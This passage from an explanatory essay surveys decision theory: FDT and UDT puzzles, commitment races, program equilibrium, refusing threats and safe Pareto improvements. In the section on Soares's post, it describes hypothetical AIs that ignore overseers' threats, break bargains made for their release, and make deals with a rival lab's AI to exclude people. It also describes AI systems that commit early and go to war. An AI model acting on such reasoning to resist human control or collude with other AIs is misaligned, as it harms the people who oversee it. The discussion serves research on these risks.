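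The gambler is an imperfect comparison because he has nothing left to decide once the dice have fallen, while the agent in front of the bomb can still save her life for $100. Another commenter, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an example that avoids this problem. A predictor bets $2 against an agent's $1 on a fair coin toss. Either side can refuse to pay after losing, and the predictor pays only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had she lost. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50 to her. If she obeys Guaranteed Payoffs, she keeps her dollar when she loses, so she never collects when she wins, and the bet is worth nothing to her.

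People sometimes follow policies of this kind in ordinary life. One reader mentions refusing to answer questions about a crime. An innocent person would do better to say she is innocent, but if she says so whenever it is true, her silence at other times will amount to a confession. Someone who dislikes lying and wants to keep her privacy may therefore decline to answer even when she has nothing to hide.

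MacAskill accepts that people can benefit from being a certain sort of person. He proposes a *global* version of CDT, which evaluates acts, characters, rules and anything else by their expected effects. By that standard, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Demski asks why we should not also evaluate the output of an algorithm given certain inputs. Left is the best output for the inputs in Bomb, because an algorithm that produces it causes the agents who run it to do well. MacAskill could agree and still say that taking Left is the wrong act. But he would then be giving opposite verdicts on a single event, since the agent's algorithm outputs "Left" exactly when she takes Left. Demski finds this unacceptable, though someone who already separates criteria for right action from decision procedures will accept it.

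### Whether the agent might be the simulation

A different defence of Left relies on the agent's uncertainty about who she is. If the predictor showed a bomb to a simulation of her, she can't tell from seeing a bomb whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, choosing Left means the real person will find Left empty and save $100.

This works well for counterfactual mugging. To decide whether to pay out on heads, Omega simulates her being told that the coin landed tails. When she hears "tails", she is equally likely to be the real person in a tails-world or the simulation in a heads-world. If she cares about what the real person gets, paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 by purely causal reasoning. According to LessWrong, CDT and EDT agents who reason this way can reach UDT's conclusion.

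In Bomb, the same reasoning gives an answer that depends on what the agent already expects to do. If she is disposed to take Left, the simulation always sees a bomb and the real person almost never does, so she is almost certainly the simulation, and Left looks safe. If she is disposed to take Right, both see a bomb, and she should think she is equally likely to be either. Taking Left would then carry a 50% chance of saving someone $100 and a 50% chance of burning to death. A causal reasoner will therefore take whichever box she already expects to take, so the argument gives a reason to adopt FDT's answer only to people who have already accepted it.

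It also requires the agent to care about the real person's money. The commenter who distinguished the two readings of Bomb says that a selfish agent should take Right. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, Left will kill her. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and can't mark one person in a history as "me". In effect, it requires agents to be altruistic towards their copies. The commenter thinks this doesn't matter for an AI, which nobody has a reason to build with selfish values, but may matter for people, who seem to have them.

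Someone answered that before opening her eyes, even a selfish person would want to bind herself to taking Left. The commenter agreed, but imagined her saying that she had never done so and that, given her values, Right was now rational. The commenter was not sure how to answer her without showing that her values were wrong.

Critics can also stipulate that the predictor made its prediction without a conscious simulation. In that case, at least one reader who otherwise rejects MacAskill's criticisms would take Right. He compares the agent to someone who wakes up in Parfit's desert after the driver has decided to save her. Another reader would take Right because the agent is more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to have encountered its one-in-10²⁴ mistake.

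That last reason can also change which *policy* is best. Suppose that before seeing anything, the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the supposed predictor just puts bombs in half of the Left boxes at random. A policy of taking Left whatever she sees then costs at least *D*/2,000,000 on average, which is worse than taking Right on seeing a bomb if *D* is above $200 million. Many people would put their own *D* higher than that, so an updateless agent with this doubt might also pay the $100. MacAskill's case stipulates that the agent has no such doubt, but readers may find it hard to keep the doubt out of their intuitions.

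### Whether Bomb is a game

Some defenders say that Bomb seems bizarre because it is a game disguised as a decision problem. Suppose a criminal can lock up a company's data and demand $100 to release it. He loses out if he attacks a company that won't pay, so he first predicts whether it will. Paying corresponds to taking Right in Bomb, and refusing corresponds to taking Left. The criminal almost never attacks a company that would refuse, but once in 10²⁴ cases he misjudges one, and it loses its data. On this account, refusing is a good strategy despite that rare loss, and many good strategies in game theory carry similar losses.

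But game theorists have not agreed that it is rational to accept the loss. In LessWrong's example, Alice says that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. If she would really do it, he won't steal, and neither of them can gain by changing strategy alone. Standard game theory nevertheless excludes this outcome because, once Bob has stolen something small, beating him up only leaves Alice worse off. It requires each move to be the best available when the time comes to make it, a condition called *subgame perfection*. UDT drops this condition and counts Alice's revenge as rational if Bob is unlikely enough to steal from people who take revenge.

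Redescribing Bomb as a game therefore makes FDT's verdict more familiar but doesn't justify it, because subgame perfection and Guaranteed Payoffs express much the same idea. The redescription also adds a motive. The criminal avoids refusers because attacking them costs him money, whereas MacAskill's predictor had nothing to gain and is dead.

The two sides therefore agree about how every policy performs but disagree about whether an agent should still choose by policy performance once she knows which branch she is in. Schwarz says about his own example that "Neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises." That seems true of Bomb as well. Bomb is good evidence that FDT conflicts with a strong intuition, but the coin bet is evidence that acting on that intuition has a disadvantage, which an agent who meets predictors would face repeatedly.

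### Two versions of UDT

Supporters of updatelessness have also had to settle disagreements about what it requires. Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, ignores observations when evaluating an output but still picks an output only for the input the agent has received. In 2010 he found a case in which it fails. Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise.

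Copy 1 asks which output is better on input "1". If it thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose A or B, the two options are worth the same, so it needs a tie-breaking rule, such as alphabetical order. Copy 2 reasons the same way and applies the same rule, so both choose A and get nothing.

UDT 1.1 has the agent compare complete policies before looking at her input. "A if I am 1, B if I am 2" and the reverse both earn $10 for each copy, and the other two policies earn nothing. The copies may still need to break the tie alphabetically, but doing so now leads them to the same *policy*, so copy 1 plays A and copy 2 plays B.

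The first version can also settle on a worse answer when the copies ought to agree. In an example from LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and lets her ask for $10 or $20. She gets nothing if her request differs from the one she would have made had the coin landed the other way. Suppose she assigns probability *q* to her other self asking for $10 and treats *q* as fixed. Then asking for $10 is worth 10*q* and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − *q*), so she asks for $10 if *q* is above ⅔. Her other self does the same, so both ask for $10, as she expected. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies. Always asking for $20 is worth $20, always asking for $10 is worth $10, and asking for different amounts depending on the coin is worth nothing, so she always asks for $20.

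A defender of UDT 1.0 can answer that it would solve both problems if *M*, the function that supplies its probabilities, already connected the outputs in the right way. Such agents exist mathematically, but whoever wrote *M* would have had to know the solution beforehand, so UDT 1.1 is still an improvement. It settles how an agent coordinates with her own copies, but not how she should deal with different agents who are also choosing policies.

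### When the coin is a digit of pi

Omega could replace the coin with a mathematical fact. It asks the agent for a large random number *n* and looks at the *n*th digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega asks her for $100. If it is even, Omega pays her $10,000 if she would have paid on an odd digit. Before she calculates the digit, she should think a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as before, but she then calculates it and finds that it is odd.

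If the coin were physical, the agent could point to a possible world in which it landed heads. But no possible world has an even digit in that place, so an agent who pays gives up $100 for the sake of a mathematical impossibility. She can still say that paying was the better policy given her credences before the calculation. But to act on those credences, she must be updateless about logic as well as about her observations, and UDT 1.1 doesn't provide for that. A UDT 1.1 agent computes the value of each policy, and if she learns the digit while doing so, the rest of her computation depends on it.

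This gap has a practical consequence in *agent simulates predictor*, which cousin_it listed as an open problem in 2010. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so she can work out what it predicted by simulating it. Whatever the answer, taking both boxes is then better by $1,000. The predictor can't simulate her, but it can foresee this from a general description of how she thinks, so it leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000. A human who can't simulate the predictor might get the million. The agent would do better not to calculate the prediction, but cousin_it said that the formal versions of UDT had "no concept of 'stop thinking'".

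Vladimir Nesov, another participant in that discussion, replied that this predictor might as well be a rock, since its answer doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Dai disagreed thirteen years later. He argued that the forecast depends on what kind of agent she is, because it is based on the fact that a UDT 1.1 agent isn't updateless about logical facts. An obvious remedy would be to make her updateless about them too, but he said it was still unknown how to do this without causing other problems.

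One difficulty is how far back she should go. For the trillionth digit of pi, she could use the credences she had a minute ago. But Omega could instead use the first digit after the decimal point, which she has known since school is 1, an odd number. To treat odd and even as equally likely, she would have to use the credences she held before she learned any geometry, and she may have had no such credences. If she went back further still, she would lose the arithmetic she needs to compare policies.

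The other difficulty is that the answer depends on which prior she goes back to. With these payoffs, paying is the better policy if her earlier credence that the digit was even was above 1/101, or about 1%. An updateless agent who started at 50% will pay, while one who started at 0.5%, because of a faulty rule of thumb about pi, will refuse. Calculating the digit would bring ordinary Bayesians with these priors into agreement. The two updateless agents will agree about the digit but still disagree about whether to pay, because they ignore the calculation when choosing. Updatelessness can therefore preserve disagreements that evidence would otherwise have removed, which is a problem for anyone who expects careful reasoners to converge by this route.

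### Dai's doubts

The inventor of UDT is now among those who doubt it. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, writes that he is "really not sure" whether it is even on the right track. He thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute may have made a mistake by presenting FDT to philosophers as a clear advance, and that they might have taken more interest in the claim that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. Before UDT there was one major open problem, the dispute between CDT and EDT. Dai lists several more, and says that as far as he knows, nobody has a definitive solution to any of them:

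- **Selfish values**, which humans seem to have and UDT can't represent. They lead an agent to want different things before and after she finds out who she is.
- **Logical updatelessness.** Nobody knows how to make the most obvious version of it work. Agents can also race to commit themselves before they have thought about what others will do.
- **Anthropic reasoning**, which concerns what to infer from one's own existence or place in the world. UDT treats rival views about this as different preferences, and Dai asks whether that is right and where the preferences would come from.
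- **Mixed populations.** A few undetected CDT agents among many UDT agents can do better than the majority, by defecting against people who cooperate.
- **Games in general**, which are more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
- **Human limitations.** UDT assumes that an agent can read her own source code and work out which other programs resemble it. People can't do this.
- **Logical counterfactuals.** It is unclear how to define what would follow from a different output, and whether any definition leads to reasonable decisions.

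In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a standard example of anthropic reasoning, Beauty goes to sleep and someone tosses a fair coin. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the other waking. Each time, she can buy a ticket for $1 that pays $1.60 if the coin landed tails. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in tails on waking should be ½ or ⅔, and the ticket is worth buying only if it is ⅔. If Beauty is a UDT agent, she never assigns this credence. She compares policies by their expected value before the toss. If she cares about her *total* winnings, buying is worth ½ × (−$1) + ½ × (2 × $0.60) = $0.10, so she buys. If she cares about her *average* winnings per waking, it is worth ½ × (−$1) + ½ × $0.60 = −$0.20, so she declines. Her choice therefore depends on which winnings she cares about, and someone who thought there was a correct credence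 may feel that UDT has replaced the original question rather than answered it.

Some of these problems count less against UDT because other theories face them too. CDT and EDT agents also have to reason about logical facts they haven't worked out, and selfish agents have conflicting wants whatever theory they follow. But most of the problems arise when people try to extend UDT from simple decision trees, where it is well defined, to the situations its supporters want it for. Dai says he mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to *metaphilosophy*, the study of how philosophical problems get solved.

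### A trade between two risks

Even with a good theory of logical uncertainty, an agent might not know what to be updateless about. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, grants that anyone who only wants to maximise expected value according to a fixed prior should be updateless, but he doubts whether an agent should want to commit to the prior she happens to have.

Learning helps an agent act well in situations she can't foresee. But if her later choices depend on what she learns, she stops coordinating with the versions of herself who would have learned something else, and others can exploit the way she will respond. If she could list every use for a fact in advance, she could get the benefit of learning without these drawbacks. For example, she could plan to use the digit of pi if a quiz host asks for it and to ignore it if Omega appears. Real agents can't make such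 a list. They also can't learn everything and decide afterwards which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything they had learned.

An agent who updates on everything risks being exploited, but one who stops updating early risks acting on her mistakes from that time for the rest of her life. Soto thinks the second risk is serious when dealing with other sophisticated agents. Someone who commits to bargaining aggressively after three seconds of thought doesn't know what she has failed to consider. He compares highly updateless agents to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth by staking nearly everything on each favourable bet, while more cautious gamblers tend to survive longer. He adds that agents who update freely might still lose most of their resources through exploitation.

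Infinitely many partly updateless theories lie between the two extremes, and they differ in the kinds of information they have an agent act on. Soto and Demski developed a framework, based on logical induction, that leaves the choice of information as a free parameter. Another researcher has unpublished results suggesting that updateless policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run if few facts are harmful to learn. Yet another recommends giving up talk of counterfactuals and updating on everything.

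Some readers objected that a good prior would already allow for its own gaps. An agent who knew she might have overlooked something important could adopt a policy of learning more before committing. Soto agrees that this helps, but says the prior has to end somewhere, and he thinks it ends long before it contains enough to justify a permanent commitment. The objection is right about policies the agent can formulate, and nothing in UDT forces her to commit hastily. But it doesn't help with considerations she has never thought of, because she can't include them in a policy.

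Soto also considers whether superintelligent AI systems would all arrive at the same degree of updatelessness and so cooperate easily. He puts the probability below one half, because their choices about what to learn would depend on their priors and on the order in which they happened to think about things. A more intelligent agent would also face more intelligent opponents, so their reactions would be no easier to predict.

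## What these theories prescribe when such agents meet each other

UDT 1.1 lets an agent coordinate with her own copies, but it doesn't guarantee coordination between two UDT agents who want different things or started from different priors. Each agent's best policy depends on which policy the other chooses.

### Dividing ten dollars

Suppose two such agents can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it, and get nothing if they don't. A *firm* agent refuses anything under $9, and she adopts this rule before thinking about what the other agent will do. A *flexible* agent works out what the other insists on and accepts the rest. Two flexible agents take $5 each. The first sum in each cell goes to the agent whose policy heads the row:

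| | Other agent is firm | Other agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | $0, $0 | $9, $1 |
| Flexible | $1, $9 | $5, $5 |

If an agent has credence *q* that the other is firm, firmness is worth 9(1 − *q*) to her and flexibility is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so firmness is better if *q* is below 0.8. Two agents who each expect the other to be flexible will therefore both be firm and get nothing.

The game has three *equilibria*, meaning combinations of policies in which neither agent can gain by changing only her own. In two of them, one agent is firm and the other is flexible. In the third, each is firm with probability 0.8, so they fail to agree 64% of the time and average $1.80 each.

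FDT doesn't select one of these. If the other agent runs a different decision function, an FDT agent has to treat his policy as a fact about the world, just as a CDT agent would. Partial similarity helps less here than in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a probability of 0.001 was enough to favour cooperation. Suppose the other agent's policy matches hers with probability *r*, because it depends on the same function, and is flexible otherwise. Being firm is then worth 9(1 − *r*) and being flexible is worth 5, so she should be firm unless *r* is above 4/9.

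### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their present options came about. Such agents are both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to anyone whose threat is credible. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does.

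"Before" here refers to the order of steps in an agent's reasoning, not to clock time. Each agent learns about the other as it thinks, and yields to any commitments it has learned of so far. A rule of refusing anything under $9 works if the other agent discovers it while still undecided, even if the two agents live centuries apart.

Choosing a policy early doesn't settle which agent gets to commit, because both can choose early. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An agent then has to weigh the two risks Soto describes. Thinking longer improves her commitments, but it also makes her more likely to learn of the other agent's commitments and give way to them. Both agents would do better if they both learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit early.

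Wei Dai raised a smaller version of this difficulty in an early discussion of UDT. One agent is tempted to cheat a second, who follows UDT and so adopts a policy of punishing cheating even at a cost to himself, like Alice with Bob. But if the first agent also follows UDT, she may decide to cheat whatever she predicts, expecting the second agent to foresee this and conclude that punishment is pointless. "Never cheat, always punish" and "always cheat, never punish" are both equilibria. Subgame perfection would rule out the first, but UDT drops that condition without replacing it.

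The worst outcome occurs when two agents make commitments without knowing about each other's. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. The two systems go to war when they meet years later.

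Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and the second has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives each of them $5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of the most she could use, which is $6.67 for the first agent and $3.33 for the second. If each insists on the standard that suits her better, their demands add up to $11.67 and they get nothing. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and both standards rest on reasonable axioms.

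Kokotajlo adds that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything at the time.

One reader objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side finds out about it. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, a driver can throw out her steering wheel to show that she can't. The other driver can wear a blindfold so that he can't see this. If both wear blindfolds, neither gains by throwing out the wheel. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) relied on a similar idea, that an agent can resist another's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. When two agents divide $10, one who refuses to look at the other avoids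 being pushed down to $1, but if both refuse, both may have chosen to be firm.

### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky answered Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to others' commitments. If he thinks $5 is fair and the other player demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then averages slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so the demand gains her nothing, however early she committed to it. If she demands $9, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/9.

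Yudkowsky's rule improves on total refusal. If the other player believes that $6 is her fair share, they reach a deal about five times in six, and the responder averages about $3.33. This small disagreement about fairness wastes about $1.67 of the $10 on average, whereas total refusal would waste all of it. The 2025 proposal fell back on a similar claim, that its method could keep a small overlap between commitments from growing into a disaster. Larger disagreements waste more. Against a demand for $9, the responder averages about $0.56, compared with $1 if he always agreed.

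Another participant replied that the same trick works in the opposite direction. A player could check whether you follow Yudkowsky's rule and which division you consider fair, then punish you in proportion to how far your idea of fairness is from his own. If you adapt to him, you will adopt his idea of fairness. Whether to shape the other player's incentives or respond to his depends on which of you will adapt, and the two of you may disagree about that. An AI has a reason to be stubborn if it starts out believing that most others are simulating it and will adjust to what they find.

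Yudkowsky said he expected sufficiently smart agents to play so that neither has a reason to try to be more sophisticated than the other. His critic considered this another, more abstract notion of fairness, and asked why most powerful agents should share it. Dai said he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need.

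Kokotajlo accepts that agents who deserve to be called rational will probably handle these cases gracefully. But he worries that people will build systems that don't, because experts asked what rationality is will likely offer CDT or textbook game theory. He also suggests that an agent could keep thinking but avoid considering what hostile agents might commit to until it has found a good way to bargain.

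### Programs that read each other's code

Logical decision theorists often have in mind agents who can recognise each other. The mixed populations in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* are a problem because their members can't recognise each other. Suppose they meet in random pairs for a single prisoner's dilemma, and let *c* be the share of hidden CDT agents. With the earlier payoffs, a UDT agent who cooperates averages (1 − *c*) × $1,000,000. A CDT agent facing the same mix of opponents averages exactly $1,000 more. The UDT agents still do better by cooperating than by defecting, as long as their choices match and *c* is below 0.999, but their cooperation also benefits the CDT agents.

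Moshe Tennenholtz studied the opposite extreme in a 2004 paper that introduced *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a computer program to act for her. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs an act. For the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets $1,000,000. If only one player submits it, her program defects, so the other player can get at most $1,000.

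Players don't need a logical decision theory to do this. A player's choice of program causes the other program to act differently, so a CDT agent who expects the other player to submit Tennenholtz's program will submit it too. But the program is brittle, because an extra space or a renamed variable makes two programs with the same purpose defect against each other.

Mihály Bárász and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, removed this weakness in 2014. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It may look as though two FairBots would each wait for the other, but Löb's theorem, which caused trouble for the agent choosing between two bills, makes them cooperate:

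1. Let *S* be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. Suppose a proof of *S* exists. Each program will find that the other cooperates, so each will cooperate and *S* will be true.
3. The formal system that the programs use can carry out step 2 for itself, so it proves "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *S*. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

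The two programs can be in different languages and search for proofs in different orders, provided that each acts on what it can prove about the other. If its proofs are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited. But it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it would get $1,000 more by defecting. To avoid this, a second program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector before it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against the program that cooperates with everyone.

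FairBot, as first described, has unlimited time to look for proofs. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, and showed that these programs still cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. In the same year, Oesterheld described a program that doesn't use proofs. It cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations cooperates outright. Every level above copies this, so both programs cooperate.

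### The folk theorem

This method can also produce outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that nearly any outcome is an equilibrium of some pair of programs if it gives each player more than she can guarantee herself whatever the other does. This is called a *folk theorem*, after older results about repeated games. In such a pair, each program plays its part in the chosen outcome if it recognises the other, and otherwise holds the other player to her guaranteed minimum.

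Each player in the prisoner's dilemma can guarantee herself $1,000. If the first player's program always cooperates and the second's cooperates only 10% of the time, the first player averages $100,000 and the second $1,000,900. The first player has no reason to change her program, since the second would respond by defecting and leave her with $1,000 at best. The second player could cut his rate of cooperation to just above 0.1% and she would still do better to accept. Even the standard example of mutual benefit therefore contains a bargaining problem, which people tend to overlook because equal treatment is the obvious solution when the payoffs are symmetrical.

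In the division of $10, each player's guaranteed minimum is $0, because the other player can always refuse to deal. Every division that gives both players something is an equilibrium, and so are wasteful outcomes, such as each player getting $2 and the remaining $6 going to no one.

More robust programs don't remove the ambiguity. In work presented in 2025, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer extended Oesterheld's simulation method. The folk theorem also holds for these programs if they share a source of random numbers. Proof-based programs have the same problem. A program that takes $9 if it can prove that the other will accept $1 will do very well against some opponents, but it will fail to reach an agreement with a copy of itself.

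Meulemans and colleagues reach a similar position without giving agents access to each other's code. They define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best given its beliefs, including those about how closely the other agent resembles it. They prove that their self-predicting agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if the true hypothesis about the world is among those the agents consider. But an unequal division can be as stable as an equal one, because if one agent expects the second to hold firm and the second expects the first to give way, both expectations will come true.

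Two players can therefore share a theory of rational choice, know that they share it, and fully understand each other's programs without the theory determining how they divide the gains. They could add a principle of fairness, but they would have to agree on it before either submitted a program. If each chooses her program without knowing what the other will choose, they face a commitment race again.

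### Refusing threats

Supporters of logical decision theories often say that their agents don't give in to threats, because threateners choose victims who will give in. FDT agents refuse to pay the blackmailer for the same reason. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares 2022) applies this reasoning to people who hope to control a powerful AI by threatening to run many copies of it and treat them badly. Giving in would attract more such threats, so the AI ignores them.

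Whether this policy is best depends on who is making the threats. Some threateners act only if they predict that the victim will pay. Others threaten everyone and carry out the threat if they aren't paid. With the sums from the earlier blackmail case, a demand for $1,000 and harm worth $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if fewer than one threatener in 1,000 is of the second kind. FDT alone therefore doesn't imply that an agent will refuse threats, because that also depends on which threateners the agent expects to meet.

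Soares accepts something like this. He says that an AI could give in to someone who would carry out a threat even knowing that it would do no good, but only if no other agent it might meet would then have a reason to become such a person and hide the evidence. He argues that real agents would do exactly that to take the AI's resources, so it refuses everyone. He adds that people who defend a threat by saying it might work have already lost, because they have shown that their behaviour depends on the AI's answer.

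This argument assumes that the threatener moves second in logical terms, predicting the victim's policy before deciding whether a threat is worthwhile. Critics answer that both face much the same choice, since each can adopt a policy that depends on the other's or one that doesn't. A victim who refuses regardless of the threatener's policy, or a threatener who threatens regardless of the victim's, does well if the other side adapts. If neither adapts, the threatener carries out the threat and both lose.

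The stubborn policy of threatening everyone can be a sensible choice for a threatener. If carrying out the threat costs him $10 and success brings him $1,000, he makes money on average when more than one victim in 101 gives in. If it costs him $1,000,000, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, more than 99.9% of victims have to give in. FDT agents therefore have much more to fear from threats that are cheap to carry out, particularly if they live among CDT agents who pay.

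In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considered a version of this problem in which people can't hide their dispositions from each other. On a desert island, one man becomes a *threat-fulfiller*, who always carries out his threats, and forces another to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The victim can escape by becoming a *threat-ignorer*, since a threat-fulfiller who can see this has no reason to threaten him. But then the first man forgets this and threatens to kill him unless he hands over a coconut. The victim ignores the threat, as he is now disposed to, and the first man blows up the island. Parfit concluded, as he did about the man who took the drug, that it was rational for the victim to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it.

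It is also hard to say what a threat is. Parfit called "I shall do X unless you do Y" a warning if doing X would be worse only for you, and a threat if it would be worse for both of us. By that definition, "I shall refuse the deal unless you give me $9" and "I shall refuse the deal unless you give me $5" are both threats. An agent who ignored all such threats would ignore every price and every limit others set. To distinguish extortion from ordinary bargaining, she needs a baseline for what each side may reasonably ask, which brings back the disagreement about fairness.

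### The dispute over Soares's post

Soares wrote his post to correct what he saw as a common misunderstanding of logical decision theories. Some people hoped that an AI that followed one would leave humanity part of the universe out of a general spirit of cooperation. In his example, an AI that wants only paperclips cooperates when doing so yields more paperclips, and it defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

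For a bargain to work, the people deciding whether to release the AI must base their decision on what it would later do. Suppose they examine its code, guess that there is a 50% chance it will hand over half the universe, and release it because an expected quarter of the universe sounds acceptable. They would also have released an AI that looked the same but intended to keep everything. So the AI gains nothing by keeping its side of the bargain. Soares thinks that anyone who could read an AI's mind well enough to tell the two apart could probably build one that shared human values, and so wouldn't need the bargain.

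People who accept much the same decision theory have disagreed about what it implies. One commenter thought Soares had answered the wrong claim, because the serious suggestion was that the AI might use between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on people, while most of his post was about it giving them half the universe. Soares had also discussed a single star system, about 10⁻²⁴ of what the AI could reach. He expected a superintelligence to become so sure that its creators' decision hadn't depended on its own that giving people even that much would be a waste.

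Another reader suggested that people in other branches of a quantum multiverse, who had built an AI that shared their values, might offer the paperclip maximiser resources to spare the people in this one. Soares doubted that the trade would be worth the resources needed to arrange it. Those people could spend the same resources directly on good lives, and they would have to guess which of many strange goals to advance in exchange. He allowed that they might give up some stars in return for an asteroid for humans in many places. A reader whose own preferences are nearly satisfied by a tiny fraction of the universe thought such trades offered much more. How much an agent will give up to protect people in other branches depends on how quickly additional resources lose value to it, which is a matter of preference, not decision theory.

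The commenters also disagreed about who would win a negotiation. Soares remarked that if people could verify an AI's commitments, they wouldn't have to offer it half the universe. They could demand that it design an AI that served human values in return for 0.1%, and if it refused, they could store it on a disk and try another. One reader answered that the AIs people might create could all adopt a policy of rejecting anything worse than an even split. Each would then expect to gain more than if they undercut one another, and people would have to agree. The reader also thought that if a rival laboratory was about to release its own AI, the first AI could make a deal with that one and exclude people altogether. In each argument, one side commits and the other adapts, but logical decision theory alone doesn't determine which side commits.

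Dai thought Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the hope that Soares was criticising, because Yudkowsky's early comments on timeless decision theory had seemed to Dai to imply that people could cooperate with a much smarter agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky doubted he had ever called such agents friendly. He said they coordinate well with each other and not so well with humans, and that the "dumb" players in his old example were meant to be far more capable than people.

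One commenter hoped that a complete version of UDT would have an agent go back to a point before it knew which agent it was, and so give weight to everyone's interests. He said he hadn't thought about this much and it might be crazy. Another reader suspected that how widely an agent sees logical correlations is a free parameter, like its prior or its utility function. One agent might see itself as linked to anything that reasons roughly as it does, and another only to near-exact copies. He thought, without much confidence, that both attitudes could survive reflection. If he is right, two agents could both endorse logical decision theory and still not cooperate, because one sees no connection between their choices.

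### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't be relied on to agree about a division might still agree to make disagreement less harmful. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In 2021 Oesterheld and Conitzer defined a *safe* Pareto improvement for people who send representatives to bargain for them. The people change their representatives' instructions so that, however the bargaining would have gone, the new result is at least as good for each side. They don't need to know how their representatives would have bargained, but they must assume that the representatives will treat two games with the same structure in the same way.

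An earlier idea, *surrogate goals*, shows how this might work with threats. An agent arranges to care as much about someone burning a particular worthless sheet of paper as about a real injury, and to respond to either threat in the same way. A threatener loses nothing by threatening to burn the paper instead. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the only loss is a sheet of paper.

But a milder disaster can make agents bolder. Suppose that two firm agents dividing $10 now get $0.50 each instead of nothing. By the earlier calculation, firmness is then the better policy whenever *q* is below 0.89, up from 0.8. If they get $1 each, firmness never does worse than flexibility. Making the disaster milder is safe only if both sides still bargain as they would have otherwise.

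Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé addressed part of this problem in 2024, with programs that can renegotiate. These programs first compute what they would otherwise have done. If the outcome is inefficient, meaning that some alternative would be a Pareto improvement on it, they look for an alternative that both players prefer. They show that each player prefers to submit such a program, given certain assumptions about her beliefs. Roughly, she must not expect the other player's program to treat her worse because she is willing to renegotiate. They also show that, under similar assumptions, each player will renegotiate far enough to guarantee herself at least the lowest payoff she gets in any efficient outcome.

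If the only efficient divisions of the $10 are $9–$1, $5–$5 and $1–$9, this minimum is $1 each. The players avoid the worst result without first agreeing on what would be fair. But if the $10 can be divided in any way, each player gets nothing in one efficient division, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this minimum in general.

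The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda for safe Pareto improvements in April 2026. One researcher who debated Kokotajlo wants people to leave the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable future systems and focus on putting these safeguards in place before those systems make any commitments. Even if this succeeds, it would not determine who gets the $9. Both sides would also have to adopt compatible safeguards, and an agent that has already committed to ignoring everything about the other will not notice an offer to renegotiate.

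## Whether reflection has brought people or AI systems closer to agreement

The claim that careful reasoners will settle on one decision theory is partly a prediction, and we can now compare it with some evidence. Philosophers have been reflecting on Newcomb's problem since 1969. More recently, researchers have given similar problems to language models, which are AI systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text.

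### What philosophers answer

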